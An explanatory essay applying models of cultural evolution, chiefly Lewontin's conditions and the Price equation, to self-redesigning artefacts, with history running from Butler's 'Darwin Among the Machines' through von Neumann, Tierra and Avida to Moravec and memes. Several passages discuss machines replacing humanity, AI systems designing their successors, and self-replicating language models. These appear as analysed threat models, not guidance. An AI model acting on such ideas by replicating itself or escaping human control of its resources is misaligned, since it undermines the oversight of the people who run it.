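# Do Models of Cultural Evolution Apply to Artefacts That Redesign Themselves?

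## The conditions for evolution, and what self-redesign changes

Cultural evolution is change over generations of learners in the ideas, habits and techniques that people pick up from one another. Biologists and anthropologists began to model it in earnest in the late twentieth century, using equations from population genetics with a tune or a way of knapping flint in place of a gene. The approach has always had critics, many of whom object that people do not copy a tune the way a cell copies DNA.

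In models of cultural evolution, an artefact is something that people make, copy and alter. Some computer programs now do part of the altering. A self-redesigning artefact changes its own design or designs its successor, and the new version makes the next changes. Researchers disagree about whether these models describe such artefacts, and about the larger claim that machine intelligence is a further stage of evolution after genes and culture. Samuel Butler published an early version of that claim in 1863, four years after *On the Origin of Species*.

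### Lewontin's conditions, replicators and fitness

The usual minimal conditions for natural selection come from the geneticist Richard Lewontin. *The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three principles: individuals in a population differ, the different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates, and offspring resemble their parents in how much they contribute to later generations. While these conditions hold, the population evolves. Cake recipes in a village meet them. The recipes differ, guests ask for some more often than others, and the version a guest takes home resembles the host's.

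Lewontin's condition for inheritance requires only a correlation between parent and offspring, whatever the mechanism, and he listed culture among the possible sources of that correlation. Natural selection also doesn't require scarcity. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster than the other.

People who speak loosely of evolution tend to forget that it requires inheritance. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, on the site Read the Sequences, gives the example of stars. A star that burns longer is more likely to be in the sky at any given time, but later stars don't inherit its traits, so we shouldn't expect stars to build up complicated machinery for burning longer. Companies compete, go bankrupt and occasionally spin off new companies, but a new company resembles its parent only loosely, since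 much of a company's character comes from its senior people.

*Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith 2007) corrects Lewontin's wording by pointing out that fitness itself need not be heritable. If tall people have more children in one generation, and height runs in families, average height rises even if height has no effect on fertility afterwards. Godfrey-Smith also declines to add some writers' condition that variation be random. Natural selection can act on variation that is already biased towards useful changes, although selection may then explain less of the result. This point matters most for self-redesigning artefacts, because their variation is far from random.

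A replicator is anything that spreads as copies and whose own features affect how many copies there are. A chain letter is one, because its threat of bad luck gives people a reason to send it on. The biologist Richard Dawkins built his account of evolution on replicators and the "vehicles" that carry them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* recounts that the philosopher David Hull proposed the word "interactor" for whatever interacts with its environment as a whole and so causes some replicators to be copied more than others. When a cake recipe spreads through a village, the recipe is the replicator and the cake is the interactor, since guests who like the cake copy the recipe. A program that rewrites itself doesn't keep these roles separate, because the running program is the interactor and also edits the code that its successor will inherit.

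Godfrey-Smith denies that natural selection needs replicators. He requires only that parent and offspring resemble each other more than individuals drawn at random from the two generations do. A program that designs its successor can meet this weaker requirement even if it never produces a copy of itself.

Copying fidelity is how closely a copy resembles its original. A photocopy of the recipe card has high fidelity, and a recipe dictated over a bad telephone line has low fidelity. Fidelity determines how many generations the effects of selection can accumulate over. Yudkowsky gives the error rate of DNA as about one per hundred million bases per generation, which is low enough for a gene with a 3% advantage to spread over 768 generations and for another gene that depends on it to evolve. If a company's great-great-grandchildren hardly resemble it, the effects of selection among companies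 accumulate for about four generations and then are lost. Software can combine near-perfect copying with very weak family resemblance. A computer copies a file exactly, but a program that designs its own descendants may have little in common with them after a single generation, as Harris (2026) observes in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*.

Fitness is the number of copies or descendants a type leaves, or its expected share of them. It does not measure quality, so a recipe for a superb cake has a fitness of zero if the baker never lends out the card. Counting offspring can also mislead, because it ignores how quickly a type reproduces. Godfrey-Smith imagines two types that both split into two offspring, one after a day and the other after two days. The first multiplies by 2 every day and the second by about 1.41. For self-designing AI systems, Harris takes fitness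 to be the amount of computing resources that people allocate to a program's descendants, so people determine fitness for as long as they control the computers.

### The Price equation

George Price worked as a chemist on the Manhattan Project and much later took up evolutionary theory in London. Price (1995), in *The Nature of Selection*, a paper from about 1971 that appeared only after his death, called for a single mathematical theory of chemical, sociological, genetical and every other kind of selection. His best-known contribution to such a theory is an equation, which Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, gives in this form (with lighter notation here):

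Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

The letter z stands for any measurable trait of a parent, and Δz̄ is the change in the trait's average from one generation to the next. A parent's relative fitness, w, is the factor by which its lineage's share of the population changes, so w averages 1 across the population. Δz is the change in z from a parent to its offspring.

The covariance, Cov(w, z), is the selection term, the part of the change that arises because some types leave more descendants than others. It is positive when parents with higher trait values tend to have higher fitness. The expectation, E(w Δz), is the transmission term, the part that arises because descendants differ from their parents. It averages those differences, giving more weight to parents with more descendants.

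The derivation requires no biological assumptions. Let q be a type's share of the population, w its relative fitness and z its trait value. One generation later, its share is qw and its trait value is z + Δz, so the new average is the sum of qw(z + Δz) over all types. Subtracting the old average, the sum of qz, gives the change in the average. The terms without Δz sum to the covariance of w and z, because w averages 1, and the terms with Δz sum to the transmission term.

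Suppose there are a hundred copies of some device in two designs, and that each design has a performance score.

| Score | Copies | Fitness | Share before | Share after selection | Score of successors that add 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80 | 1 | 80% | 72.7% | 15 |
| 20 | 20 | 1.5 | 20% | 27.3% | 25 |

The average score at the start is 12. The 80 weaker devices leave 80 descendants and the 20 stronger ones leave 30. If every descendant is an exact copy, the new average is 1,400 divided by 110, or about 12.73, a rise of 0.73 due to selection. Suppose instead that every design also adds 5 points to its successor. The average then reaches 17.73, a rise of 5.73, and the transmission term supplies 5 of those points, about 87% of the total. Selection is as strong as before, and a 50% advantage in reproduction is large by the standards of genetics, but a modest improvement at each redesign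 has a much larger effect on the average.

Suppose we change the case so that better designs are also better designers, with the weaker type adding 2 points to its successor and the stronger type adding 8. The unweighted average improvement is then 3.2 points, but the transmission term is 3.64, because the stronger type also has more successors. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law*, splits the transmission term this way, into the average change and a covariance between fitness and change. The transmission term can therefore include a reproductive advantage for good designers, which someone who looked only at the selection term would miss.

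Geneticists can usually ignore the transmission term because, as Nettle (2020) explains in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, the average difference between parent and offspring is zero, apart from special cases. Cells copy DNA faithfully and without regard to its content, and mutations are random with respect to function. Lasting genetic change in one direction is therefore good evidence of selection. Human learners, however, forget, simplify and embellish, and they tend to do so in consistent directions.

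Nettle illustrated this by simulating populations of 1,000 singers over 20 generations. Each newcomer learned from five singers in the previous generation, and songs varied in how unpredictable they were. In one run, learners preferred singers with simpler songs and reproduced what they heard accurately on average. In another, they chose teachers at random and simplified the songs slightly through memory lapses. In a third, they preferred singers with complicated songs but could not quite reproduce them. Songs became simpler in all three runs, and the graphs look nearly identical, though selection caused the change in the first, was absent from the second and favoured complicated songs in the third. The populations are highly simplified and Nettle built the biases in by hand, but they are enough to show that a trend alone does not reveal its cause.

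The two terms can also cancel. Godfrey-Smith reports the philosopher Robert Brandon's example of twelve individuals who vary in wealth. The richer ones leave more offspring and wealth is strongly heritable, but some offspring end up slightly poorer than their parents. The selection term is about +0.11 and the transmission term about −0.11, and the next generation looks exactly like the last, even though all three of Lewontin's conditions hold in the sense that most biologists give them.

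Lewontin's conditions still apply when artefacts redesign themselves, but the transmission term matters more and has a different source. In genetics the term is close to zero. In culture it comes from people, and early modellers of culture used the term "guided variation" for improvements that learners make before passing something on. A self-redesigning artefact makes some of these improvements itself, and the size of the next improvement can depend on the results of the last one.

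### Degrees of self-redesign

In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) complain that researchers use the same family of "self-" words for both a model that corrects its own draft and an agent that rewrites its own code. For studying evolution, it is more useful to classify artefacts by how much of their own design they can alter, and by whether the altered version then makes the next alteration.

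Artefacts that people redesign are at the bottom. An axe is one example. A chatbot that corrects a mistake in its own answer also belongs here, because the correction doesn't change the chatbot itself. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) calls this kind of correction local improvement, as opposed to changes that persist into later use.

The next level consists of artefacts that adjust their own settings, such as a thermostat that learns when a household gets up. In software, the equivalent is a program that searches for good values of the numbers that govern its training. Programs that rewrite their own code are a level higher, because they can acquire parts and procedures that nobody gave them. The top level consists of systems that design a successor, for instance by planning and training a new model. Chen and colleagues describe a similar continuum, taken from an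 essay by the AI company Anthropic, that runs from people writing all the code, through agents that write code under direction, to agents that design and train the models that replace them. According to the essay, Anthropic's model Claude was writing over 80% of the company's merged code by May 2026, while people still chose which problems mattered.

The line between self-redesign and mere adjustment falls between settings and code. Li, Li and Li (2026), in *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N*, propose four operational criteria for what they call recursive self-design:

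- There is a target AI system whose architecture, tools, workflow, prompts, memory or code someone can inspect and modify.
- An AI-driven process proposes the changes, as opposed to random perturbation or patches by human authors.
- An external task or measure supplies feedback on each change, and that feedback influences which descendants survive.
- The survivors can serve as the starting point for later rounds.

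Li and colleagues express the contrast with tuning in symbols. In ordinary optimisation, a search procedure moves a point x around a fixed space of possible designs, D, so D at step t + 1 equals D at step t. In recursive self-design, the system S that searches and acts itself changes from step to step, in response to feedback and within constraints that people set. A new retry count would be weak evidence of this, while a new editing tool or method of ranking candidate solutions would be stronger evidence, since it alters how the system approaches later tasks. Changes to the code around a system's neural network are enough to qualify if they materially alter how the system uses the network, even if the network itself stays the same. Of the four public systems they score, only the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own program, meets every criterion in full.

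Other researchers draw the line elsewhere. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) counts automated tuning among the weak loops of recursive improvement that are arguably already running, whereas Li and colleagues would leave it out. Roman Yampolskiy's older scheme, which *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) adopts, has a stricter requirement for its highest level. The lowest level is self-modification without improvement, as in computer viruses that scramble their own code to avoid detection. The middle level is improvement within a fixed framework, and the highest requires that the ability to improve has itself improved. According to that paper, no deployed system has convincingly reached the highest level. This does not contradict the score that Li and colleagues give the Darwin Gödel Machine, because their criteria require only that modified versions go on to make modifications, not that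 they become better at it. The definition of a self-redesigning artefact doesn't require this either, which is right for a question about evolution because a lineage can evolve without getting better at evolving.

Identifying the artefact is a harder problem. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) stresses that recursive improvement need not mean one AI rewriting itself; it can involve AI agents, human researchers, automated tests and computing infrastructure working together. What redesigns itself is then something like a laboratory with people in it, and the software's share of the credit is a matter of degree. Most published work is still of this mixed kind. Chen and colleagues found that nearly all the papers in their survey study improvement against a fixed external standard, with people auditing the results.

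### Three separate questions

Discussions of machine evolution often conflate three questions: whether anyone can write an evolutionary model of artefacts that redesign themselves, whether such a model predicts anything about them, and whether machine intelligence is a new stage of evolution.

A model is easy to write down because the Price equation, which is true by definition of its terms, applies wherever someone can list two sets of things and say which members of the later set descend from which members of the earlier one. Researchers already use it on knowledge in open collaboration systems, where successive users modify the same artefact. Frank derives from it a common form for natural selection, Bayesian updating and the standard methods for training neural networks, and he says the result is "not an empirical hypothesis". The equation works even for a single program that replaces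 itself with one successor after another. With only one type there is no variation in fitness, so the selection term is zero and the transmission term accounts for all the change. One may call that evolution, but the equation would then only record a series of design changes.

Predicting evolution with the Price equation requires extra assumptions. Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues have compared the equation to a footballer's remark that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side, which is correct but uninformative. Gardner replies that a child learning the game needs to hear exactly that, and that the equation defines selection in full generality, which no model with specific assumptions can do. Both are right, because the equation is useful as a definition but not as a forecast. In the worked case, the arithmetic doesn't determine whether the next redesign will add 5 points,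 add 1, or take some away. A forecast needs a theory of how fitness and improvement change from one generation to the next. Harris attempts one, and an early result is that fitness need not rise. In a chain of programs that each design the next, fitness can keep falling unless the model includes further conditions. Data to test such theories are scarce. *From AGI to ASI* describes the dynamics of recursive improvement as poorly understood, with no historical precedent on which to fit a forecast.

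The mathematics cannot settle whether self-redesign begins a new stage in the history of life, because the same identity applies equally well to bacteria, songs and the training of neural networks. A larger transmission term is not evidence either way. A new stage would require something like a major transition, an evolutionary change that creates a new kind of reproducing individual or a new way of passing on information, and self-redesign may not qualify. *From AGI to ASI* sorts recursive improvement into three mechanisms and matches each to a process that already shaped human intelligence: changes to code and hardware correspond to genetic evolution, the reuse of tools, papers and other data to cultural evolution, and the division of labour among AI systems to cooperative evolution. The main difference it finds on the genetic side is that AI systems have fast and fine-grained access to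 their own blueprints. Whether faster access to an old mechanism makes a new stage depends on how one defines a stage.

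## Machines as heirs of life, 1863 to 1991

Samuel Butler, a young Englishman, was farming sheep in New Zealand when he first read *On the Origin of Species*. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of nineteenth-century ideas about machine evolution, he published an anonymous dialogue on Darwin's theory in a Christchurch newspaper, *The Press*, in late 1862. In June 1863 the newspaper printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, signed "Cellarius", which argued that human beings were creating their own successors.

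### Butler's mechanical kingdom

Butler thought that plants had slowly developed out of the mineral world, that animals had followed, and that a "mechanical kingdom" had now begun. It had started with the lever, and its most impressive member so far was the *Great Eastern*, the largest steamship of the day. Watches had descended from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and might one day drive clocks to extinction. He thought usefulness to people did for machines what natural selection did for plants and animals, since people kept making useful machines and let the others die out.

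The comparison between machines and living things extended to vestigial organs. In *The Machines*, from the later novel *Erewhon*, a character examines the narrator's tobacco pipe and supposes that the small knob under the bowl was once broad and flat, so that a lit pipe could stand on a table without marking it. He thinks the knob shrank as people stopped using it that way.

Butler predicted in the letter that people would go on giving machines more power to regulate themselves, until that power served machines as intellect had served humanity. We would then be to machines what horses and dogs are to us. He expected machines to treat us kindly, because they would still need people to feed them, mend them and help them reproduce. He nevertheless ended by demanding that every machine be destroyed, and added that if this was impossible, people were already enslaved.

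It's hard to say how much of this Butler believed. He says in *Erewhon* that he rewrote and enlarged the letter in 1865. It grew into three chapters of the novel, which appeared in 1872 and describes a country whose people destroyed their machinery after reading a learned treatise against it. In a preface to *Erewhon*, Butler regretted that some reviewers had taken these chapters for an attempt to make Darwin's theory look absurd. He also gave a good deal of space in the novel to a reply to the treatise. Later writers used much of the treatise's reasoning in earnest, so it is worth following whether or not Butler held the conclusion.

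The treatise, which begins in the chapter *The Book of the Machines*, relies heavily on the speed of machines' progress. Its fictional author compares their progress in the last thousand years with that of conscious beings over a supposed twenty million. He fears the rate at which machines are turning into something else, rather than any existing machine. But the rate alone doesn't show that machines evolve by selection, because engineers improve each design before they build the next, and that improvement belongs to the Price equation's transmission term.

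### Clover, bees and steam engines

*The Machines*, the middle of the treatise's three chapters, answers the objection that machines have no reproductive system. It defines a reproductive system as a system for reproduction, and machines already make nearly all other machines. People have to set those machines going, but red clover also needs a visit from the bumblebee before it can set seed, and nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system. The bee is part of clover's reproductive system, and people could be part of the machines' reproductive system in the same way.

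A second objection is that machines don't produce their own kind, since no thimble ever made a thimble. The treatise points out that a butterfly doesn't produce a butterfly either, but lays an egg that becomes a caterpillar and then a chrysalis. The treatise's better reply is that a steam engine, though we think of it as one thing, is more like a city. Specialised machines breed each part of the engine, and a further department puts the parts together. A mechanical kingdom where only some classes of machine are fertile isn't odd, because most ants and bees don't breed either.

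These replies refute the claim that machines can't evolve because people make them. Lewontin's conditions hold no matter who builds the engines, if one year's engines resemble the previous year's and useful designs leave more successors.

The comparison with bees is weaker on another point. A bee carries the clover's hereditary material in pollen but neither reads nor edits it. The plan of a steam engine was in drawings and in the heads of engineers, who changed it whenever they had a better idea. People therefore not only passed on what the engines inherited but also stored it and supplied most of the variation. The 1863 letter acknowledged some of this, describing machines as entirely dependent on people to continue their species, at least until the machines developed reproductive organs of a kind people could hardly conceive.

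The treatise has a cleverer account of selection. Animals improve because they struggle with one another, and machines, which cannot struggle, "have got man to do their struggling for them". Apart from the joke about the machines' intentions, this is an economic claim. A manufacturer who keeps inferior machines loses business to one who buys better ones, so competition among people spreads the better machines, whether or not anyone wants machines in general to advance. People's dependence on machines then makes this process hard to stop. The fictional author reckons that people would be extinct in six weeks if they lost every tool and all knowledge of mechanics, so he settles for destroying the improvements of the last three hundred years.

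In the reply that Butler printed in the last of the three chapters, machines are limbs that people keep outside their bodies. A spade lengthens the forearm, and a train is a foot that five hundred people can own at once. On this view, the steam engine is a stage in human evolution and has no separate lineage to compete with ours. Butler had tried out the idea in another article for *The Press*, and he says it led to the theory of his later book *Life and Habit*.

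Finding a machine that multiplies against the interests of the people who house it could settle which of the two views is right, because such a machine would be hard to regard as a limb. There was no such machine to examine in 1872.

### Von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton

In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann treated machine reproduction as a problem of logic. Organisms produce offspring as complicated as themselves, and over long periods their descendants have become more complicated. Von Neumann wanted to know whether a machine could do the same. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, and a machine that builds another apparently has to contain a full plan of the other, plus the equipment to carry it out, so one would expect complexity to fall with each generation of machines.

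Von Neumann presented a solution at a symposium in September 1948, published as *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*. He gave a fuller one in lectures in Illinois in December 1949, which Arthur Burks edited after von Neumann's death as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*. Von Neumann imagined a large container in which unlimited numbers of simple parts float about. The parts are of about a dozen kinds, including rigid girders, "muscles" that contract, organs that weld or cut connections, and switches that process signals. He asked how the parts must be organised, and ignored fuel, energy and how the parts themselves were made.

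The machine has three units and a description:

- The constructor, A, takes a description of any machine and builds that machine out of the floating parts, using up the description as it goes.
- The copier, B, takes any description and produces two copies of it. It doesn't need to understand what it copies.
- The control unit, C, switches A and B on in the right order, joins the results together and cuts them loose.
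- The description is a long chain of girders. At each joint a side piece is either present or absent, so the chain works like a punched tape of ones and zeros.

Suppose we attach to A + B + C a chain that describes A + B + C. To reproduce, C first has the copier turn the chain into two identical chains. C then has the constructor build a new A + B + C from one chain, which it consumes. Finally, C ties the remaining chain to the new machine and releases the pair. The offspring has the same units and description that its parent started with, so it can repeat the process. Burks noted that making only two copies leaves the parent without a chain, and that making three would let both machines go on reproducing.

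The constructor follows the description as a builder follows a blueprint, while the copier duplicates it as a pattern of marks, as a photocopier does. The machine needs both. If it only followed the description, it would build an A + B + C with no chain attached, which could not reproduce. Adding the chain to the list of things to build would not solve this, because the chain would then have to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain a description of that description, and so on forever. *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter on the history of such designs, credits the double use of the description with avoiding this regress. Copying avoids it because the copier can duplicate the chain without needing a description of it. Pesavento, in *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*, describes a later computer implementation that reads its tape in the same two ways.

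Von Neumann also answered the suspicion that the argument is circular. He had defined A and B before mentioning any particular machine for them to work on, and C works with any machine, so he could legitimately choose A + B + C itself as the machine to be built.

### Why the description is inherited and the body is not

To study mutation, von Neumann added a fourth unit, D, which can be any device and plays no part in reproduction. The chain now describes A + B + C + D, so each new machine includes a D. A mutation is a random change to one element, and its effect depends on where it happens.

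| Where the change occurs | What the offspring is like | What happens later |
|---|---|---|
| D in the parent's body | Normal, with an ordinary D | The change disappears with the parent |
| A, B or C in the parent's body | Usually incomplete or missing | The line usually ends |
| The part of the chain that describes D | Has an altered device, D′ | All later generations have D′ |
| The part of the chain that describes A, B or C | Has a faulty A, B or C | The line usually ends |

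Suppose D is a lamp, and an accident turns the parent's lamp from white to red. The constructor works from the chain, not from the parent's lamp, and the chain still specifies a white lamp, so the offspring gets a white one. If the accident instead alters the chain so that it specifies a red lamp, the copier duplicates the error. The parent's lamp stays white, but the offspring has both a red lamp and a chain that specifies one.

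Von Neumann considered the capacity for inheritable mutation part of what it means to reproduce. A growing crystal makes more of itself, but hardly anyone would call that self-reproduction in the full sense. Five years before the discovery of the double helix, he compared the description to a gene and the copier's work to the duplication of genetic material. He thought the comparison was imperfect because a real gene probably contains only general cues, not a complete plan of the organism.

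The rule that bodily changes are not inherited follows from this design and needn't hold for machines in general. Von Neumann considered another design, a machine tool that examines an object, lists its parts and their connections, and builds a copy from the list. Such a tool would copy the red lamp too. He preferred the chain because it is easy to copy from one end to the other, whereas a machine's parts connect in all directions, which makes it hard to keep track of the ones already listed.

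A self-redesigning artefact breaks the rule in another way. In von Neumann's automaton, nothing the machine does and nothing that happens to it alters the chain, except by accident. A program that tests itself, finds a fault and corrects its own source code does alter its chain, and its successors inherit the correction. The description is still used twice, but the machine now also edits it.

Von Neumann showed less about evolution than about reproduction. He argued that machines below a critical level of complexity, which he guessed at millions of parts, can build only simpler machines, while machines above it can build equal or more complicated ones. But a constructor needs a longer description to build a more complicated machine, and in his lectures he gave no source of better descriptions except random mutation. In a list of questions for his later work, he promised proofs for self-reproduction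 but left evolution partly open, because nobody had a good definition of an "efficient" automaton. He abandoned the unfinished manuscript in about 1953, and Burks worked out how to complete the design.

### Tierra and Avida

At the end of the 1980s, Thomas Ray, a biologist at the University of Delaware, applied random mutation to self-copying programs on real computers. Such programs could have been dangerous. In November 1988 a student's self-copying program had spread across the research network and halted work at many universities and laboratories. About a year later Ray visited Los Alamos, where Christopher Langton and Doyne Farmer, who were founding a field they called artificial life, advised him to change his plan. He built a simulated computer with its own instruction set. Programs written for it were meaningless data to any real machine, so they could not run or spread outside the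 simulation.

This system, Tierra, had a memory of 60,000 instructions. Ray started it with a single program, the ancestor, which he wrote by hand in 80 instructions. The ancestor found its beginning and end, calculated its length, reserved a block of memory of that size, and copied itself there one instruction at a time. It then released the copy as a separate program with its own share of processor time. When the memory filled up, a routine called the reaper deleted programs, usually the oldest first, although programs that made errors moved forward in the queue for deletion. Random changes to the memory and occasional copying errors created variation. Ray set no task and gave no score, so a program's fitness depended only on how many copies it made before it was deleted.

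Shorter programs had an advantage because they took less time to copy, and much shorter ones soon appeared. Some were only 45 instructions long and had lost their copying routine. A Tierran program finds a routine by searching nearby memory for a matching pattern, and the search can extend into other programs, so the short programs could run a neighbour's copying routine. They were parasites that could not multiply without a host nearby, and when they became too common they ran short of hosts and declined.

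Some hosts then evolved resistance. Other programs began to exploit the parasites. When a parasite borrowed the copying routine of one of these programs, it used its own processor time to copy that program instead of itself. Later, programs appeared that could reproduce only in groups of close relatives, as did cheats that took advantage of them.

Ray reports that evolution also made the programs' algorithms 5.75 times more efficient within a few hours. The ancestor needed 839 steps to copy itself, and a descendant of 22 instructions needed 146. Evolution also produced a technique that programmers call unrolling the loop. The ancestor's copying loop checked whether it had finished after each instruction it moved, while an unrolled version checked after every three and so spent less of its time checking.

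How impressive this is depends on what Ray had built in. Tierra's ancestor program could already copy itself, so that ability did not evolve. Ray chose the memory limit, the reaper's rules and the mutation rates, and he designed the instruction set so that a program with a random change in it still had a fair chance of running. That last choice matters a great deal because, as Farmer and Belin (1990) observed in *Artificial Life*, random variation in the computer viruses of the time was almost always destructive. Ray did not design parasitism, resistance to it, or the shorter and faster copying routines.

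Self-replication is also easier in Tierra than in von Neumann's container, because a Tierran program doesn't have to build a body. The simulated computer will run any string of instructions in its memory. The program needs a copier but no constructor, which helps to explain how 80 instructions, and later 22, were enough. The same string is both the running program and the text that it copies, so a change to it can alter the program's behaviour at once and pass to its descendants. This was not self-redesign, because the changes were errors that Ray's system introduced, and no program proposed or tested a change to itself.

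Farmer and Belin describe another simulation, which needed less initial structure. Steen Rasmussen and colleagues had adapted Core Wars, a game in which programmers write programs that compete for control of a computer's memory. In their version, VENUS, the programs mutated and each memory location received a steady supply of resources, much as land receives sunlight. When the supply was generous, primitive self-copying programs arose from random starting conditions, though the researchers had given those conditions some structure.

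Avida, which Charles Ofria, Christopher Adami and Titus Brown began in 1993, adapted Ray's approach for controlled experiments. In the best-known one, which Richard Lenski, Ofria, Robert Pennock and Adami published in 2003, the ancestral program could only copy itself. The researchers gave programs extra processor time for performing logical operations on numbers, and more for harder operations. The hardest was to compare two numbers bit by bit and report where they matched. This operation evolved in 23 of 50 populations, but in none of another 50 where the simpler operations brought no extra processor time.

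The control shows that the complicated function depended on simpler ones that were rewarded along the way. People had chosen which functions to reward, so Avida's programs evolved under a mixture of natural selection and something closer to breeding, but people had not chosen the routes the programs took to the hardest function. A researcher could follow each route mutation by mutation, including steps that had temporarily made a program worse.

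### Moravec's mind children

By the late 1980s some researchers were again predicting, without Butler's irony, that machines would succeed humanity. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in *Mind Children* (1988) that intelligent machines would be our descendants by culture in the way that children are our descendants by genes. He borrowed the idea of a "genetic takeover" from the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith, who had suggested that the first hereditary material was clay crystals, and that organic molecules began as useful accessories to the crystals and ended by replacing them. Moravec thought that culture stood to genes as those molecules had stood to clay. The argument runs roughly as follows:

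1. Human beings inherit culture as well as genes, and culture changes much faster.
2. Culture still needs human bodies and brains to carry it on, but machines do a growing share of the work.
3. The computing power that a given sum will buy grows exponentially, and will match the human brain within decades.
4. Machines will eventually be able to maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without help.
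5. Societies that decline to build such machines will lose ground to those that build them.
6. Culture will therefore continue in machines, and genes will lose their place in the process.

For the third premise, Moravec put the brain's computing power at about ten trillion calculations per second by scaling up an estimate for the retina. He expected a supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a personal computer by 2030. The fifth premise is Butler's point that people do the struggling on behalf of machines.

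The main difficulty is the step from the third premise to the fourth. Fast hardware can't improve itself without suitable software. To be completely independent, machines would also have to run the mines, chip factories and power stations they depend on. In Butler's terms, the clover would have to do without bees, and growth in computing power isn't evidence that it can. The takeover from clay is only a hypothesis about the origin of life, so it illustrates the conclusion but does little to support it.

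### Farmer and Belin's premises

Farmer, the physicist who had advised Ray, and the lawyer Alletta Belin first asked what counts as alive. They listed eight properties, among them self-reproduction, a stored representation of oneself, a metabolism, and the ability to evolve, and checked a computer virus against each. The virus did well because it copied itself, stored its own code, and used its host computer's energy much as a biological virus uses a cell's metabolism. It did worst on evolution because, although viruses could be arranged in a family tree, human programmers had made nearly all the changes between branches.

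Those programmers were in the same position as Butler's engineers. Viruses are nevertheless the case that was missing in 1872, because they multiply against the interests of the people whose computers they infect. They are hard to describe as those people's limbs, though one could still call them limbs of the people who wrote them.

The essay circulated as a Los Alamos report in 1990 and came out in a conference volume in 1991. Its argument for a successor has these premises:

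1. Life is a pattern in space and time, and no particular material is essential to it.
2. Artefacts can have the properties of living things, and computer viruses already have most of them.
3. Within fifty to a hundred years people will design organisms that reproduce and evolve into something other than their original form.
4. Control over the evolution of these organisms will pass to the organisms themselves. They will hand on improvements that they acquire, and deliberate design will replace random variation.
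5. Evolution of this kind will be far faster than that of plants and animals.

Farmer and Belin concluded that the arrival of artificial life would be the most significant event since humans emerged, and that its effects could exceed those of the industrial revolution or nuclear weapons. Butler's fictional author wanted to smash the machines and Moravec was content to be replaced by them, but Farmer and Belin wanted people to start shaping the new organisms at once, because the result could be disastrous or beautiful.

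The fourth premise is the one later models examine. Lo and Zhao (2026) quote it in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* as an early statement of what they call agent-directed evolution, and build equations to calculate how much speed such evolution would add.

The idea of an artefact that redesigns itself combines three claims, about who decides which variants reproduce, whether acquired improvements are inherited, and where new variants come from. Each can be true without the others. A dog breeder decides which dogs will mate, but the mutations in the litter are still random. The writer of a computer virus in 1990 designed every new version deliberately, with no contribution from the virus itself. A program could also find an improvement by blind trial and error and write it into its successor, which would then inherit an acquired trait that nobody had designed.

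The fifth premise doesn't follow from the fourth unless the designer's changes are usually improvements. Random changes to ordinary software are so destructive that even a mediocre designer should do better. But a designer who is wrong about what counts as better will make the same sort of mistake in each generation, and later generations will inherit those mistakes as reliably as the successes. Deliberate design can therefore speed up change in a lineage without speeding up its improvement.

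No system existed in 1991 that could test any of this. Tierra's programs evolved but didn't design anything, and computer viruses were written by people. Self-replicating language models did not appear until more than three decades later. The third premise is still untested, since the period Farmer and Belin gave for it runs from about 2040 to 2090.

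## Memes and the first equations of cultural transmission, 1976 to 1985

Moravec's 1988 argument for machine successors treated culture as a second system of inheritance. By then, a few biologists and anthropologists had spent fifteen years working out how such a system might behave. Their models describe people who learn from one another, and include artefacts only as things people learn to make.

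### Dawkins's meme

Dawkins (1976) introduced the best-known idea of the period, the meme, without equations. In *Memes*, a chapter of *The Selfish Gene*, he argued that genes are only one kind of replicator and that human culture had recently produced another. A meme is an idea, habit or technique that passes from brain to brain by imitation, such as a tune, a catchphrase or a way of building arches. Dawkins shortened the name from "mimeme", which has a Greek root.

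Dawkins's best non-human example was the song of the saddleback, a New Zealand bird. On an island off New Zealand, P. F. Jenkins found that the males shared about nine songs, and that young males learned songs from their neighbours rather than inheriting them genetically from their fathers. Occasionally a bird miscopied a song, and other young birds learned the new version accurately. The songs therefore meet two of Lewontin's conditions, variation and inheritance, even though they are not passed on through genes.

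Dawkins argued that a cultural trait may have spread because it is good at spreading, whether or not it benefits its carriers. A gene for celibacy would soon die out in most species. But if marriage would take time and attention that a priest could otherwise spend influencing boys who haven't yet decided what to do with their lives, the habit of celibacy could spread from priest to boy even though no priest had descendants. Biologists who ask what a trait is good for therefore have to specify whether they mean the survival of the trait or of its carriers.

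According to Dawkins, successful memes need the same qualities as successful genes: longevity, fecundity and copying fidelity. He thought the lifetime of any one copy was unimportant, since the tune of "Auld Lang Syne" would survive him even though the copy in his head would not. He thought fecundity, the rate at which a meme produces new copies, mattered much more. He admitted to being "on shaky ground" about fidelity. He had taken many ideas from the biologist Robert Trivers, but had changed their emphasis and mixed them with other people's before passing them on.

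The notes to the 1989 edition of *The Selfish Gene* describe a copying error that spread. Robert Burns wrote "For auld lang syne", but nearly everyone now sings "For the sake of auld lang syne". Dawkins argues that children learn the song by hearing it in a crowd, where the "s" and "k" of "sake" are audible even if only one person in twenty sings them, so children pick up the wrong words without preferring them.

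This proposal is hard to turn into a model. A tune may be one meme, but Dawkins did not know whether a symphony is one meme or hundreds. He suggested treating whatever people copy intact as a unit, so a phrase from Beethoven's Ninth became a meme when a broadcasting station adopted it as a call sign. This working rule is reasonable, but it identifies the unit only after people have copied it.

Dawkins also didn't specify how copying works. He used "imitation" to mean almost any way for an idea to get from one head to another. In the later notes he supposed that a meme must be a pattern of connections in the brain that re-forms in one brain after another, and admitted he had been uneasy about saying so explicitly because people knew so little about brains. Critics of memes later emphasized this gap.

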